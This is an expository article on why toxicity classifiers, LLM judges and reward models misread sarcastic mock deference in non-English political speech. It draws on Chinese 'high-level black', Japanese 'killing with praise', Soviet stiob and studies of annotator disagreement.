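# How preference and toxicity models misread sarcastic mock deference in non-English political speech

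## What mock deference is and how models score text

Mock deference is insincere praise, loyalty or submission used to criticise someone powerful. For example, a resident might thank the mayor for the splendid new swimming pool, meaning a flooded underpass. People who share the speaker's situation usually catch the meaning, but others may hear a compliment.

Software also processes a great deal of political speech. Toxicity classifiers label or score text as hateful, abusive or otherwise harmful, and platforms use them to moderate posts. Reward models, also called preference models, score a chatbot's replies, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Both kinds of model learn from examples that people or other models have judged, and both can misjudge a politely worded sentence with a critical meaning. Political speech outside English adds difficulties because many languages have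 little labelled text to train on, and some have grammatical systems of respect that speakers can use to mock the person they are addressing.

### Polite form, impolite meaning

Irony is saying one thing to convey a different, often opposite, meaning that the speaker expects the hearer to infer. Sarcasm is irony that criticises or ridicules a target. Taylor (2015), in *Mock Politeness in English and Italian*, found that some researchers use the two words interchangeably, some treat them as separate, and some, as here, treat sarcasm as a kind of irony. Many datasets do not separate them either, and the words are hard to translate. Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026), in *SarcasTraps*, note that Turkish has no exact equivalent of "sarcasm".

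Mock politeness is speech that is polite in form but hostile or critical in meaning. The linguist Jonathan Culpeper described it in 1996 as an attack that uses "obviously insincere" politeness strategies. Michael Haugh defined it in 2014 as an outwardly polite stance that "masks or disguises" an impolite one. The hearer reaches the impolite stance through implicature, by working out something the speaker did not state. Taylor's definition doesn't include disguise and requires only a mismatch between politeness and impoliteness that leads the hearer to an impolite implicature.

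The broader definition includes cases where nothing is hidden. Wang and Taylor (2019), in *The conventionalisation of mock politeness in Chinese and British online forums*, quote a message that tells another user that people like her often get called "twattish", then signs off with "hth" ("hope that helps"). This mismatch is internal because the text contains both the insult and the helpful sign-off. In an external mismatch, the polite words clash with the situation, as when someone says "no problem" to a person who has failed to thank them. The difference matters for models because an internal mismatch is contained in the input, while an external one depends partly on information outside it.

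Mock deference is mock politeness aimed at authority. In Wang and Taylor's example from the BBC comedy *Yes, Minister*, a civil servant begins "with the greatest possible respect", and the minister asks whether another insult is coming. The phrase is so familiar in hostile use that it signals the insult. Exaggerated praise, as in the Chinese genre known as "high-level black", often contains no such signal, so readers have to infer the mismatch between the praise and what the writer means.

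### What the hearer has to know

Recognizing mock deference takes knowledge of the facts, the speaker's stance, and how people in that setting normally address one another. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong et al., 2026) gives an example from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. A consort warmly congratulates a rival on conceiving within a few days. Everyone in the hall knows that the Emperor has scarcely visited the rival, so the congratulation raises the question of whose child it is. The Empress catches this and cannot smile. A less astute consort knows the same facts but takes the remark as sincere praise. The hearer therefore needs to know the facts and also suspect how the speaker feels about the rival.

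Stance is central to Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of irony, in which the ironist echoes someone else's thought and rejects it. In an example that Taylor reproduces, Peter calls it a lovely day for a picnic, it rains, and Mary repeats his words. In this theory, mock praise of a leader echoes official praise. To understand the irony, the hearer has to know that such praise is in circulation and that this speaker does not believe it.

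Norms of address matter most in languages that build respect into their grammar. Korean honorifics are words and endings that mark respect for a listener or for a person under discussion. Brown (2013), in *Mind your own esteemed business*, analysed Korean television dramas and found that honorifics can convey sarcasm by themselves, most often between people who are close and would not normally use them. Park (2025), in *Korean honorifics*, gives the example of asking a close friend or relative whether mother has come home. The question is ordinary, but adding a polite ending to the verb can make it sound mocking. Both versions have the same English translation, so anyone working from the translation cannot see the difference.

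An experiment in *Impoliteness, Identity and Power in Korean* (Lee, 2020) shows how people judge politeness when they know the polite forms and little else. Viewers watched clips of South Korea's defence minister facing legislators in 2010, after the sinking of the warship *Cheonan*. He kept to formal, highly polite speech while brushing questions aside, and at one point complimented a legislator on an excellent judgement. This is a borderline case of mock deference because a minister is powerful too, though he was answering to parliament. On the five clips where the groups differed significantly, ten novice learners of Korean rated him "polite" or "very polite" in 25 of 50 ratings, while ten native speakers never did. Many of the novices took his even tone as courtesy. In explaining their ratings of the minister's clips, native speakers cited the context of the exchange 53 times and novices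 cited it twice. The difference between the groups was large, but the exact proportions should not carry much weight because the groups were small and there was only one minister.

The following post is a constructed example, in English for convenience:

> Thank you, Great Leader, for another evening by candlelight! Your faithful villagers could wish for nothing more.

Readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether this post is loyalty, criticism or abuse. If the author is a supporter at a lantern festival that the leader paid for, it is sincere loyalty. If the author's village has had power cuts all winter, it is mock deference and legitimate criticism. If the author is a city-dweller who thinks rural voters are simpletons, happy to sit in the dark for the man they elected, it is abuse aimed at villagers as a group.

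### What the models take in and put out

A toxicity classifier assigns a label or a score to a piece of text. Metin and Keküllüoğlu gave their trained classifiers the title of a discussion page followed by one user's entry, and the classifiers returned "hate" or "not hate". The input contained no information about that user or their other posts, which a reader of the candlelight post would want.

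An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to classify text or to choose between replies. The prompt contains instructions and the text, sometimes with definitions and examples, and the model answers in the form the instructions request. Metin and Keküllüoğlu prompted GPT-4.1 in Turkish for a yes-or-no hate label and a short justification. Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026), in *The Mask of Civility*, had models sort Chinese dialogues into true politeness, impoliteness and mock politeness. Judges can also give grades, as in Kang and colleagues' study, where one scores free-text answers 0, 1 or 2. If the only options are "hate" and "not hate", readers cannot tell from the label whether the judge read the candlelight post as sincere thanks, although they might be able to tell from the justification.

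A reward model takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, in which developers attach a small extra layer to a language model, and this layer turns the model's internal representation of the text into a score. The training data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a record of which reply the judge preferred. The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model:

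P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If reply A has a reward of 2 and reply B has a reward of 1, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is σ(1), or about 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, since only the difference counts. You therefore need to compare the rewards of at least two replies to learn anything about how a model handles mock deference.

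Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose the prompt contains the candlelight post and asks what it means. Reply A says that the author is grateful to the leader, and reply B says that the author is complaining about power cuts. If six annotators in ten choose A, the best-fitting gap between the rewards is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 in A's favour. That number doesn't show why the annotators split. The four who chose B may have been the only ones who had heard about the power cuts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score depends on whose comparisons are included and how the method combines them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a chatbot to produce replies that the reward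 model scores highly, so a gap in favour of A pushes the chatbot towards replies like A.

### Measuring hits and disagreement

Tests of classifiers usually report precision, recall and F1. Suppose 20 of 100 posts are hateful, and a classifier flags 25 posts, 15 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, 15/25 or 0.60. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged, 15/20 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. It is low if either precision or recall is low.

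Accuracy is a misleading measure when the target is rare. Wang and Taylor counted 2,671 uses of *hehe*, a Chinese word for laughter, in forum threads that discussed politeness. Only 65 were mock polite, although Chinese internet users voted *hehe* the most hurtful and annoying phrase in online chat for 2013. A model that never classed *hehe* as mock polite would be 97.6% accurate on these uses but have a recall of zero.

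These measures all compare a model's output with a gold label, the answer the dataset treats as correct. Gold labels in this field mostly come from human annotators, so it matters how much the annotators agreed. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement as 1 − D/E, where D is the observed disagreement and E is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

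If two annotators mark ten posts as sarcastic or not and differ on two, D is 0.2. If half of their 20 labels are "sarcastic", two labels drawn at random from the pool differ with probability 10/19, so E is 0.526 and alpha is 0.62. If instead the two disputed posts are the only ones that either annotator called sarcastic, the annotators still agree on eight posts out of ten, but E drops to 0.189 and alpha to −0.06. Rare categories can therefore produce very low alphas even when raw agreement is high.

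Low agreement also does not prove that the annotators were careless. Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) report low values on a related statistic in *CEI*, a benchmark of 300 scenarios with ambiguous remarks, and argue that indirect speech often has more than one valid interpretation. Their annotators had more context than most, since each scenario described the situation and specified which speaker, if either, held power over the other.

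### Literal reading and hostile over-reading

A literal reading mistakes mock deference for sincere praise or loyalty. A hostile over-reading mistakes harmless sarcastic criticism for hate or abuse. If the candlelight post was a complaint about power cuts, treating it as thanks is a literal reading, and treating it as contempt for villagers is a hostile over-reading.

How these errors affect test scores depends on what counts as hate. Metin and Keküllüoğlu told their annotators to work out the intended meaning of a sarcastic post first, and to label it as hate only if that meaning was hostile to a group. Criticism of one person did not qualify. Under this rule the complaint about power cuts is not hateful, so a model that overestimates its hostility and labels it as hate produces a false positive, which lowers precision. If the author had meant to sneer at the villagers, a model that treated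 the politeness as sincere would miss a hateful post, which lowers recall. On the Turkish test set, sarcasm mainly lowered recall for the trained classifiers and precision for the prompted LLMs.

A literal reading of the complaint lowers neither. The model returns "not hate", which is the correct label, even though it has misread the post entirely. This is even clearer without the post's second sentence. "Thank you, Great Leader, for another evening by candlelight!" is either thanks or a complaint, and neither is toxic, so a model that confuses them still gets full marks on a hate-speech test. The mistake shows up only when the task depends on what the author meant, as when an analyst counts posts for and against the government or a reward model scores two explanations of the post.

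## How exaggerated praise is used to criticise the powerful

Chinese internet users have two names for praise that damages the person it flatters. *Gaojihei*, "high-level black", is criticism disguised as praise. *Dijihong*, "low-level red", is sincere praise so excessive that it makes its subject look ridiculous. Red is the colour of loyalty to the Communist Party, and to "black" someone is to blacken their name. Loyalists and mockers can use the same words, which makes them hard to tell apart for a model given only the text. Japanese and Russian also have traditions of hostile praise, and in the Russian tradition it is sometimes unclear whether the speaker has a definite meaning in mind at all.

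### High-level black and low-level red

According to *High-Level Black*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese political language, the term "high-level black" began online and covers both humorous criticism and exaggerated praise meant as criticism. It reached the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, in June 2014, when a commentator accused journalists of high-level black for disparaging their own profession to discourage a top exam student from joining it. That was self-mockery rather than mock praise, and official usage has stayed loose since. In 2018, a deputy editor of the same newspaper applied the term to online jokes about revolutionary martyrs. Counting official complaints about high-level black would therefore be a poor way to measure mock deference.

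On 29 December 2016, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, posted an article on how to prevent "high-level black" of the *ming bao shi bian* kind. *Ming bao shi bian* means roughly "praise on the surface, disparagement in fact", and China Media Project translates it as "damning praise".

The phrase "low-level red" became popular because of an incident at the Suzhou marathon in November 2018. According to China Media Project's *Low-Level Red*, a volunteer tried to force a national flag into the hands of the runner He Yinli near the finish. The runner fell behind, and internet users mocked the gesture as stupid and self-defeating. The Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission called the incident "classic high-level black through low-level red" on social media. The commission was complaining about misplaced patriotism, but it applied both labels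 to a single act, which shows that officials did not always separate the two in practice.

In February 2019 the CCP Central Committee told Party members and officials not to engage in low-level red or high-level black in any form. The ban appears in *中共中央关于加强党的政治建设的意见* (2019), a set of instructions on strengthening the Party politically. The same sentence also bans obeying in public while resisting in private, and *wei zhongcheng*, literally "false loyalty", which China Media Project renders as "false reverence". The instructions define none of these terms and offer no way of telling them apart in a text. The Committee called for systems to assess officials' political character rather than their phrasing, with close examination of their loyalty, to keep "two-faced people" out of office.

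The Chinese Communist Party worries about insincere praise. Bandurski (2020), in *Working Around the CCP's Insecurities*, suspects that this worry comes from Xi Jinping's style of rule, which rests on personal authority more than on agreement among leaders. Such authority depends on many people showing believable devotion. If some of the praise might be a joke, all of it becomes weaker evidence of support. In November 2017 the Party issued a decision with three acceptable phrases for Xi's standing: "endorsed by the entire Party", "loved and respected by the people" and "fully worthy and deserving". Bandurski points out that it is circular to script praise so that it will not look insincere.

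Shortly afterwards, on 9 November, the *Qianxinan Daily*, a local Party newspaper in Guizhou province, ran an airbrushed portrait of Xi on its front page with the caption "Great Leader General Secretary Xi Jinping". The title was suspicious because until then only Mao Zedong had been called "Great Leader", and the Party was fending off talk of a new personality cult. A reader who knew neither fact would see an ordinary official compliment. The newspaper later replaced the page in its online archive with a fake version. Bandurski asks whether the caption was high-level black, meant to criticise Xi through excessive praise, or the work of a local leader who was sincere but too enthusiastic, and he leaves the question open. Sincerity seems more likely because a Party newspaper printed the caption, but that is hardly proof.

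Social media users then shared the page with undertones of scorn, which gave the unchanged caption a second meaning even if the editors had meant it sincerely.

Suppose 100 posts consist only of that caption, and that loyalists wrote 70 of them and mockers 30 (the numbers are invented). A deterministic classifier that receives only the text has to give all 100 the same label. Its best choice is "sincere", which is right for the 70 loyalist posts but takes the 30 mocking ones literally. In general, if a share *p* of identical posts is sincere, no text-only model can expect an accuracy above max(*p*, 1 − *p*) on them, even if it is larger or trained on more labelled captions. The model could accurately report a 70% chance that each post is sincere, but it would need more input to identify the 30 mocking ones.

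Most political posts contain more than a caption, and the extra words often help readers judge sincerity. Text can still leave sincerity undetermined, though how often it does is a separate question. The Chinese pair also shows why exaggeration is not a reliable sign of sarcasm, since low-level red is exaggerated too. In 2016 Pu Liye, a deputy editor at the state news agency Xinhua, greeted a visit by Xi with a poem in which his phone grew hot from typing his devotion. Internet users laughed at it, but Bandurski treats the adulation as real. A model that had learned to treat exaggeration as mockery would have misread the poem as satire.

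In other cases the setting reveals the mockery, but only to readers who recognise the words. "Able to win battles, with first-rate style" is a slogan that Xi used for the Chinese army, and it appears in large characters on top of military buildings. In May 2023 the stand-up comedian Li Haoshi joked to an audience that watching his two adopted stray dogs chase a squirrel reminded him of the slogan. China Media Project reports that his employer suspended him indefinitely and the authorities opened an investigation into the company, while Xinhua declared every word of the slogan off limits to ridicule. The linguistic cue is that Li applied a formula of loyalty to dogs, and a listener who doesn't know the formula would hear only affection for them.

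Bandurski directs the China Media Project, so its dictionary and his article are not independent sources. The 2019 instructions independently confirm that the leadership took both terms seriously, but they don't show whether anyone has read a particular caption or joke correctly.

### Killing with praise in Japan

The Japanese word *homegoroshi* means "killing with praise". Its best-known political case dates from the autumn of 1987, when Noboru Takeshita was about to become prime minister. Every day, black trucks from a small right-wing group called Kominto blocked the streets outside his home and broadcast compliments through loudspeakers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Washes Its Political Dirty Laundry* (1992), the compliments were about how good Takeshita was at raising money, and Kominto's own name for the tactic was "crush by praising". The Christian Science Monitor's *Japanese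 Political Scandal Reveals Role of Gangsters* reports that he was hailed as someone "who is good at making money" and describes kill-by-praise as a common tactic among gangsters.

Praising Takeshita's skill with money from a loudspeaker truck is flattering if only the words are considered, and in some settings a politician might welcome it. To recognise the attack, a listener has to know that people suspected him of having money to hide. Japanese news media speculated that he feared the exposure of a past financial scandal. It also helps to know that right-wing groups used such trucks against their enemies, and that people don't deliver sincere compliments loudly enough to shake windows. A transcript of the words would leave out all of this context.

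The praise worked. According to Kominto and the head of a delivery company, senior ruling-party politicians offered the group $20 million and more to stop, but it refused. A party power-broker then asked the company's president to enlist the boss of a crime syndicate, who reached Kominto through another gangster. Kominto agreed to stop if Takeshita visited his former patron, Kakuei Tanaka, to apologise for breaking with him. Takeshita made a cursory visit, knowing he would not be let in, and the trucks went away. He later denied specific knowledge of the gangsters' part in the deal.

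Kominto said it was punishing disloyalty. Masayuki Takagi, a professor who had written a book on the Japanese right, told the Los Angeles Times that such talk was "monkey theater" and speculated that someone with damaging information had hired the group to help with blackmail. The motive is still unclear. If Takagi was right, the compliments were part of an extortion attempt, and it would be a mistake to treat them as harmless satire.

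Politeness in Japanese politics can also mislead outsiders in a more ordinary way. *Beyond acceptable criticism* (2024) analyses 3,233 questions that opposition members put to cabinet ministers in parliamentary budget committees in 2023. It concerns insults rather than mock praise, and finds that, because of the cultural setting, even mild invective signals a clear intention to damage the other politician's reputation. A reader used to a blunter political culture who judges hostility by the harshness of the words would underestimate it.

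### Late-Soviet stiob

*Stiob*, a style of parody that flourished in the last decades of the Soviet Union, is less straightforward than Kominto's case, where the speakers knew they were attacking someone. The performer adopts the language of authority so completely that the audience cannot find the joke. Borenstein's *Styob and the Soviet Superposition* quotes the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who brought the word into English-language scholarship. According to Yurchak, it was often impossible to tell whether stiob was "sincere support, subtle ridicule, or a peculiar mixture of the two".

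The formulaic language of Soviet public life made this possible. People recited eulogies to Communism for many reasons, including just to get something else done. *Ivor Stodolsky on STIOB* explains that stiob performers kept a straight face while exaggerating this gap between official form and private purpose until it became absurd. They counted it a success when the audience believed something ridiculous, and ideally no one ever found out whether they were sincere. The cue is therefore a formula of loyalty delivered with slightly too much conviction, and a listener has to know how much conviction was normal to catch it. A newcomer would have had trouble judging that, because nearly everyone recited the formulas and few paid attention to their literal meaning.

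Laughter was no reliable sign of opposition either. Ioffe and Oushakine, introducing a collection of studies on "totalitarian laughter", note that the state produced plenty of satire and comedy. They argue that irony from ordinary people marked their distance from official values. Distance is not quite the same as criticism. In Cultural Anthropology's *American Stiob*, an interview with Yurchak and his fellow anthropologist Dominic Boyer, Yurchak says that stiob let performers comment on the whole political field without being sure of their own place in it. If that is right, some stiob has no correct label, even from its author, in a scheme that offers only "supports the government" and "opposes the government".

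Yurchak also describes stiob that circulated through state media, where audiences took it at face value. Someone later recognised the parody or exposed the hoax, and Yurchak counts that moment as part of the performance. The author may therefore have wanted the first audience to read the text literally. That reading becomes an error only after the reveal, which usually appears in a different text.

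The Yugoslav group Laibach performed antifascist irony with such a straight face that even intellectuals who opposed the communist state feared audiences would take it for fascist propaganda. This complicates the distinction between literal reading and hostile over-reading, because a model that takes feigned loyalty literally will classify someone who praises a mayor as harmless, but a satirist who praises fascism as an extremist.

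People may take satire literally even when they know the performer is a comedian. Boyer mentions in passing studies of Stephen Colbert, an American comedian who played a right-wing pundit on a comedy channel, in which over half of his conservative viewers took him literally. Boyer doesn't name the studies, so the figure deserves some caution.

The style has outlived the Soviet Union. Borenstein discusses a song by the Russian band Rabfak, "Our Nuthouse Is Voting for Putin". In the verses, the singers complain about conditions in the nuthouse, but in the chorus they agree that the doctor is right and that Putin is definitely the candidate. The song itself contains the mismatch between praise and complaint, but the line about the candidate would be a campaign slogan if quoted alone.

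Russia also has an equivalent of low-level red. A movement of self-described citizens of the USSR insists that the Soviet Union never ceased to exist. Borenstein thinks its ordinary members seem sincere, but their claims sound like a parody of the nostalgia that the Russian state promotes. He concludes that stiob no longer needs an author who intends it and has become partly a way of interpreting what others say. People who label posts therefore have to choose between what the writer meant and what the audience understood, because the two can differ.

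### Deniability

Mock praise protects the speaker because they can point to the literal words, while an accuser has to spell out the implied criticism. Anyone who objects to the caption "Great Leader" must explain why calling Xi a great leader is an insult, which is awkward for a loyal official to put in writing.

How far deniability protects a writer depends on whether the accuser needs proof. On 20 February 2016, the day after Xi told state media that they must bear the Party's surname, the Shenzhen edition of the *Southern Metropolis Daily* printed his demand as its top headline. Below it was a photograph of a funeral at sea for a local industrial pioneer, with the headline "A Soul Returns to the Sea". Each headline was unremarkable alone, but readers noticed that the ends of the two, read vertically, formed the message that the media have taken the Party's surname and their souls return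 to the sea. Chinese readers are familiar with hidden messages of this type, but software that extracts each headline separately would lose it. The newspaper group fired the editor responsible, Liu Cuixia, although no one had established that she intended the message. Bandurski considers the matter unresolved.

The defence that the praise was sincere has been weaker still since 2019, when the CCP Central Committee banned clumsy but sincere praise as well as disguised mockery. An official who uses that defence may still be admitting to a violation.

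People can also come under suspicion without having said anything. In 1974 the Chinese army's newspaper printed a photograph of Mao on its front page and, on the page behind it, an obituary with a thick black border. When the page was held up to the light, the border framed Mao. Officials told the staff that this was surely no accident, and two editors had to make public confessions. Afterwards, as Bandurski recounts, the staff inspected proofs on a glass desk with a light bulb underneath.

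A speaker who uses exaggerated praise as criticism deliberately leaves out whatever would reveal the criticism, and relies on the audience to supply it. A censor in the same city may understand the remark and lack only proof, but an outside reader also lacks that understanding. Largely the same features make the remark safe to say and hard to classify.

These histories establish that people in several political cultures criticise the powerful by praising them, but they give no estimate of how common this is, and it would be hard to derive one from them. Every case here is on record because somebody noticed the mockery, usually after a scandal. Mock praise that fooled everyone went unrecorded, as did sincere compliments that nobody questioned. None of these writers tested a model on mock praise.

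Asking the speaker doesn't solve the problem. One of Liu Cuixia's colleagues anonymously told the *New York Times* that the headlines "can't have been deliberate", because nobody would dare do such a thing any more. That may be true, but a colleague might say the same to protect her if it were false. Anyone who wants a gold label for that front page has to rely on the judgement of readers, who may disagree.

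## How far annotators agree on what is ironic

Readers often disagree about whether a text is ironic, even in their own language. In *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017), annotators of English forum posts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.23 for sarcasm, compared with 0.68 for whether a post expressed disagreement. Later studies have looked at who disagrees with whom and how often readers understand what the writer meant. They cover irony and sarcasm in general and include a few examples of mock deference, but do not report a separate agreement figure for it.

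### MultiPICo and the polarisation index

For *MultiPICo*, Casola, Frenda and colleagues (2024) asked 506 people to judge whether the replies in 18,778 post-and-reply pairs from Reddit and Twitter were ironic. The collection covers nine languages (Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish) and 25 regional varieties. It has 94,342 labels, about five per pair, and 32% of them are "ironic". Casola and colleagues published every annotator's label instead of reducing the labels to one majority answer per pair, an approach researchers call perspectivism. They also published each annotator's age group, gender, nationality, ethnicity, and student and employment status.

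Casola and colleagues hired native speakers as annotators through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site. They hired about 24 for each variety, except for the varieties of English, which had about 15 each. For Arabic, they wanted people from Egypt, Iraq, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and Yemen, but could not find enough and dropped the country filter. Any native speaker of Arabic could then judge any of the five varieties, and there are no results by nationality for Arabic.

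To measure whether groups of annotators disagree with each other, Casola and colleagues used a polarisation index, or P-index. For a reply *i* and *k* groups of annotators:

P(i) = (1/k) × Σ a(G_w) × (1 − a(G))

Here a(G_w) is the agreement within group *w*, a(G) is the agreement among all annotators, and the sum runs over the groups. The index is high when each group agrees internally but the annotators as a whole do not. Agreement is based on a chi-square statistic. With two labels, the version that fits the paper's examples is a = (2p − 1)², where p is the share of annotators who chose "ironic". Its value is 1 for a unanimous group and 0 for an even split.

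In the paper's first example, a post complains that a man is completely focused on engineering riots, and the reply is "Gotta stick to your strengths". Three women and three men labelled the reply ironic, so overall agreement is 1 and the P-index is 0. In the other example, someone curses Zeus for making them mortal, and the reply joins in the cursing. Two women chose "not ironic" and two men chose "ironic". Agreement is 1 within each group and 0 overall, so the P-index is ½ × (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 1.

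With about five labels per reply, many groups have only one member, and a group of one always agrees with itself. The index is therefore well above zero even when the grouping is meaningless. Casola and colleagues compared their results with the index for random groups of the same sizes, and this comparison matters more than the raw values.

Age divided annotators fairly consistently. Grouping English annotators by generation gave an average index of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for random groups, a difference of 17%. The difference was above 10% in seven of the nine languages, but was 1% in Hindi and slightly negative in Dutch. Grouping by student status also gave a difference above 10% in seven languages, perhaps partly because students tend to be young. Only 13 of the 506 annotators were baby boomers, so the corpus is weak evidence about older readers.

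Annotators' nationality mattered less than one might expect. The index was about 20% above random in French and 14% in Portuguese, but only about 4% in English, German and Spanish.

Casola and colleagues also examined combinations of nationality and language variety. For each nationality, they took the replies that most of its annotators found ironic and compared those annotators with everyone else. The highest value in any language was 0.50, for Indian annotators and Indian English. For the other varieties of English, the Indian annotators' values were between 0.35 and 0.39. One would expect this if some Indian irony depends on knowledge that the other annotators lacked.

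The 0.50 needs some caution, though. British and Australian annotators had values of 0.45 and 0.46 on Indian English, so these texts were divisive for several groups. Each English reply had fewer than five labels on average, from a pool with five nationalities, so "most Indian annotators" often meant one person. Across the five languages with such results, only six of the 17 annotator groups had their highest value on their own country's variety, and five would be expected by chance. The Indian result may well be real, but there is little sign that people generally share a sense of irony with their compatriots.

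In *Towards a Perspectivist Understanding of Irony through Rhetorical Figures* (2025), Balestrucci, Oliverio and colleagues labelled the rhetorical figures in MultiPICo's Italian replies. They found that annotators agreed more about whether a reply was ironic when it used certain figures.

### What authors meant and what readers saw

MultiPICo does not record what the writers meant, so it can show that annotators disagree but not which of them are wrong. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) avoided this problem by asking Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, in English. The users also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it without sarcasm. After quality checks, 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets remained. Three other people then judged each tweet, and their majority label had an F1 of 0.616 when compared with the writer's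 own label.

In one of the tweets, the author thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing where, according to the author, the writer had berated them. The thanks contain no sign of this, so a reader who wasn't at the signing has to guess. A linguist labelled 82 of the sarcastic tweets "satire", a category for tweets that appear to support someone but contain disagreement and mockery. This is close to mock deference, except that the target need not be powerful.

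Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, made a similar comparison in English and Arabic. They used 1,400 texts in each language, each labelled by its writer, and 200 of them were sarcastic. Five native speakers judged each text. The table compares the speakers' judgments with those of the best model from an earlier competition on the same texts. Its four rows of counts are calculated from the paper's breakdown of correct and incorrect answers.

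| Result | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of individual readers | 0.523 | 0.525 |
| F1 of the readers' majority | 0.613 | 0.665 |
| F1 of the best model | 0.605 | 0.563 |
| Sarcastic texts the majority missed (of 200) | 39 | 50 |
| Sarcastic texts the model missed (of 200) | 72 | 24 |
| Non-sarcastic texts the majority called sarcastic (of 1,200) | 164 | 101 |
| Non-sarcastic texts the model called sarcastic (of 1,200) | 95 | 249 |

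Individual readers did worse than the model in both languages, while the majority did better. But about half of the English texts that the majority called sarcastic were not meant that way. One said only that some news was awesome to wake up to. Abu Farha and colleagues suspect that a few writers mislabelled their own texts, but it would take many such mistakes to explain 164 texts wrongly called sarcastic.

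High agreement among readers can hide how often they miss sarcasm. On average, the majority label received 86% of the votes in English and 88% in Arabic, yet the majority missed about a fifth of the sarcastic texts in English and a quarter in Arabic. Agreement was high partly because most of the texts were plainly not sarcastic.

Ironic praise of the authorities was sometimes easy to recognise. Six sarcastic English texts made positive comments about government, and the majority of readers recognised the sarcasm in all six. In a typical one, the author claimed to feel much safer knowing that London's police don't investigate crimes after they happen. The praise and the complaint are in the same sentence, so the mismatch is visible in the text itself. Both the readers and the model missed the sarcasm in a text that called Joe Biden a great president like no other. It contains no complaint,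 so they would have had to know what the author thought of Biden. That text evidently fell into a different category, so the six successes don't mean that readers always catch mock praise of politicians.

One example in the Arabic results is close to mock deference: "Oh, center of the universe, excuse us!" Its writer rephrased it plainly as "We didn't even mention you!" Readers shown both versions correctly picked out the sarcastic one, but the best model did not. Readers also did better than the model on a joke about how many good deeds a Jordanian loses while driving in "the beloved Kingdom".

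Of 21 sarcastic Arabic texts with dialect-specific words, the majority of readers missed eight and the model missed one. Abu Farha and colleagues note that the model's underlying network was trained on a billion tweets, which may have included more of some dialects than the annotators had seen. But the model also labelled 425 of the 1,400 Arabic texts sarcastic, more than twice the true number, so some of its success comes from overusing that label.

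### Annotators from another country or dialect

Indian readers can find American political sarcasm hard to follow. For *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?* (2016), Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had two experienced Indian linguists label 2,278 American tweets and 5,854 forum posts that Americans had already labeled. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. On the tweets, the two linguists had a kappa of 0.69 with each other, but only 0.52 and 0.51 with the American labels. The American annotators had averaged 0.81 among themselves.

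One forum poster claimed to be sure that Terri Schiavo was fully aware of everything George W. Bush and the religious right had done for her, and appreciated it. Schiavo was a Florida woman in a persistent vegetative state, and Bush had signed a law intended to keep her alive. She could not have been grateful, so the post is bitter criticism of the president. The Indian annotators had never heard of Schiavo and had to look her up, and their labels differed from the American one. They were excellent readers of English, so the difference came from their unfamiliarity with American politics.

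With only two annotators, some of the differences may reflect individual habits. On the forum posts, one annotator's kappa with the American labels was 0.57 and the other's was 0.29. A classifier trained on the Indian labels performed worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Readers who lack the background don't always take political sarcasm literally. For *Error Analysis of NLP Models and Non-Native Speakers of English Identifying Sarcasm* (2024), Cakebread-Andrews, Ha and colleagues had 39 non-native speakers each judge 30 comments from a set of 300 Reddit comments, half of which were sarcastic. The participants were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognised 43% of the sarcastic comments without the preceding conversation and 45% with it. The context lowered their accuracy on the non-sarcastic comments from 65% to 56%.

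The researchers then looked for words that were unusually common in the errors. Three of the top five words in non-sarcastic comments that people mistook for sarcasm came from political discussions. Three text classifiers given the same test made similar errors, so both people and classifiers seemed to label too many political comments as sarcastic. The words in missed sarcasm tended to come from everyday topics such as furniture.

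The evidence is suggestive but weak. The researchers counted words and did not report an error rate for political comments. The gold labels came from tags that commenters added to their own sarcastic comments, so an untagged sarcastic comment counted as sincere, and some of the "errors" may have been correct. Three-quarters of the participants were Japanese, and everyone was told to answer "not sarcastic" when unsure.

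*The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation* (Abu Farha and Magdy, 2022) tested whether Arabic speakers understand sarcasm better in their own dialect. Twenty-two native speakers judged 1,400 texts whose writers had labelled both the sarcasm and the dialect. Annotators generally scored highest on texts in their own dialect or in Egyptian Arabic, which most Arabic speakers know from exposure. However, Maghrebi speakers who said they were unfamiliar with Levantine Arabic did better on Levantine sarcasm than those who said they knew it. Some groups were also tiny. The Gulf group had one annotator, and only ten of the Gulf texts were sarcastic.

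Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024), in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, had much more data but didn't know which dialects the annotators spoke. They used a model to score how far each sentence diverged from Modern Standard Arabic, the variety used in schools and newspapers, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then checked how often all of a sentence's annotators agreed. Twelve of their 15 datasets concerned matters such as sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, and eight of these showed strong evidence that agreement fell as sentences became more dialectal.

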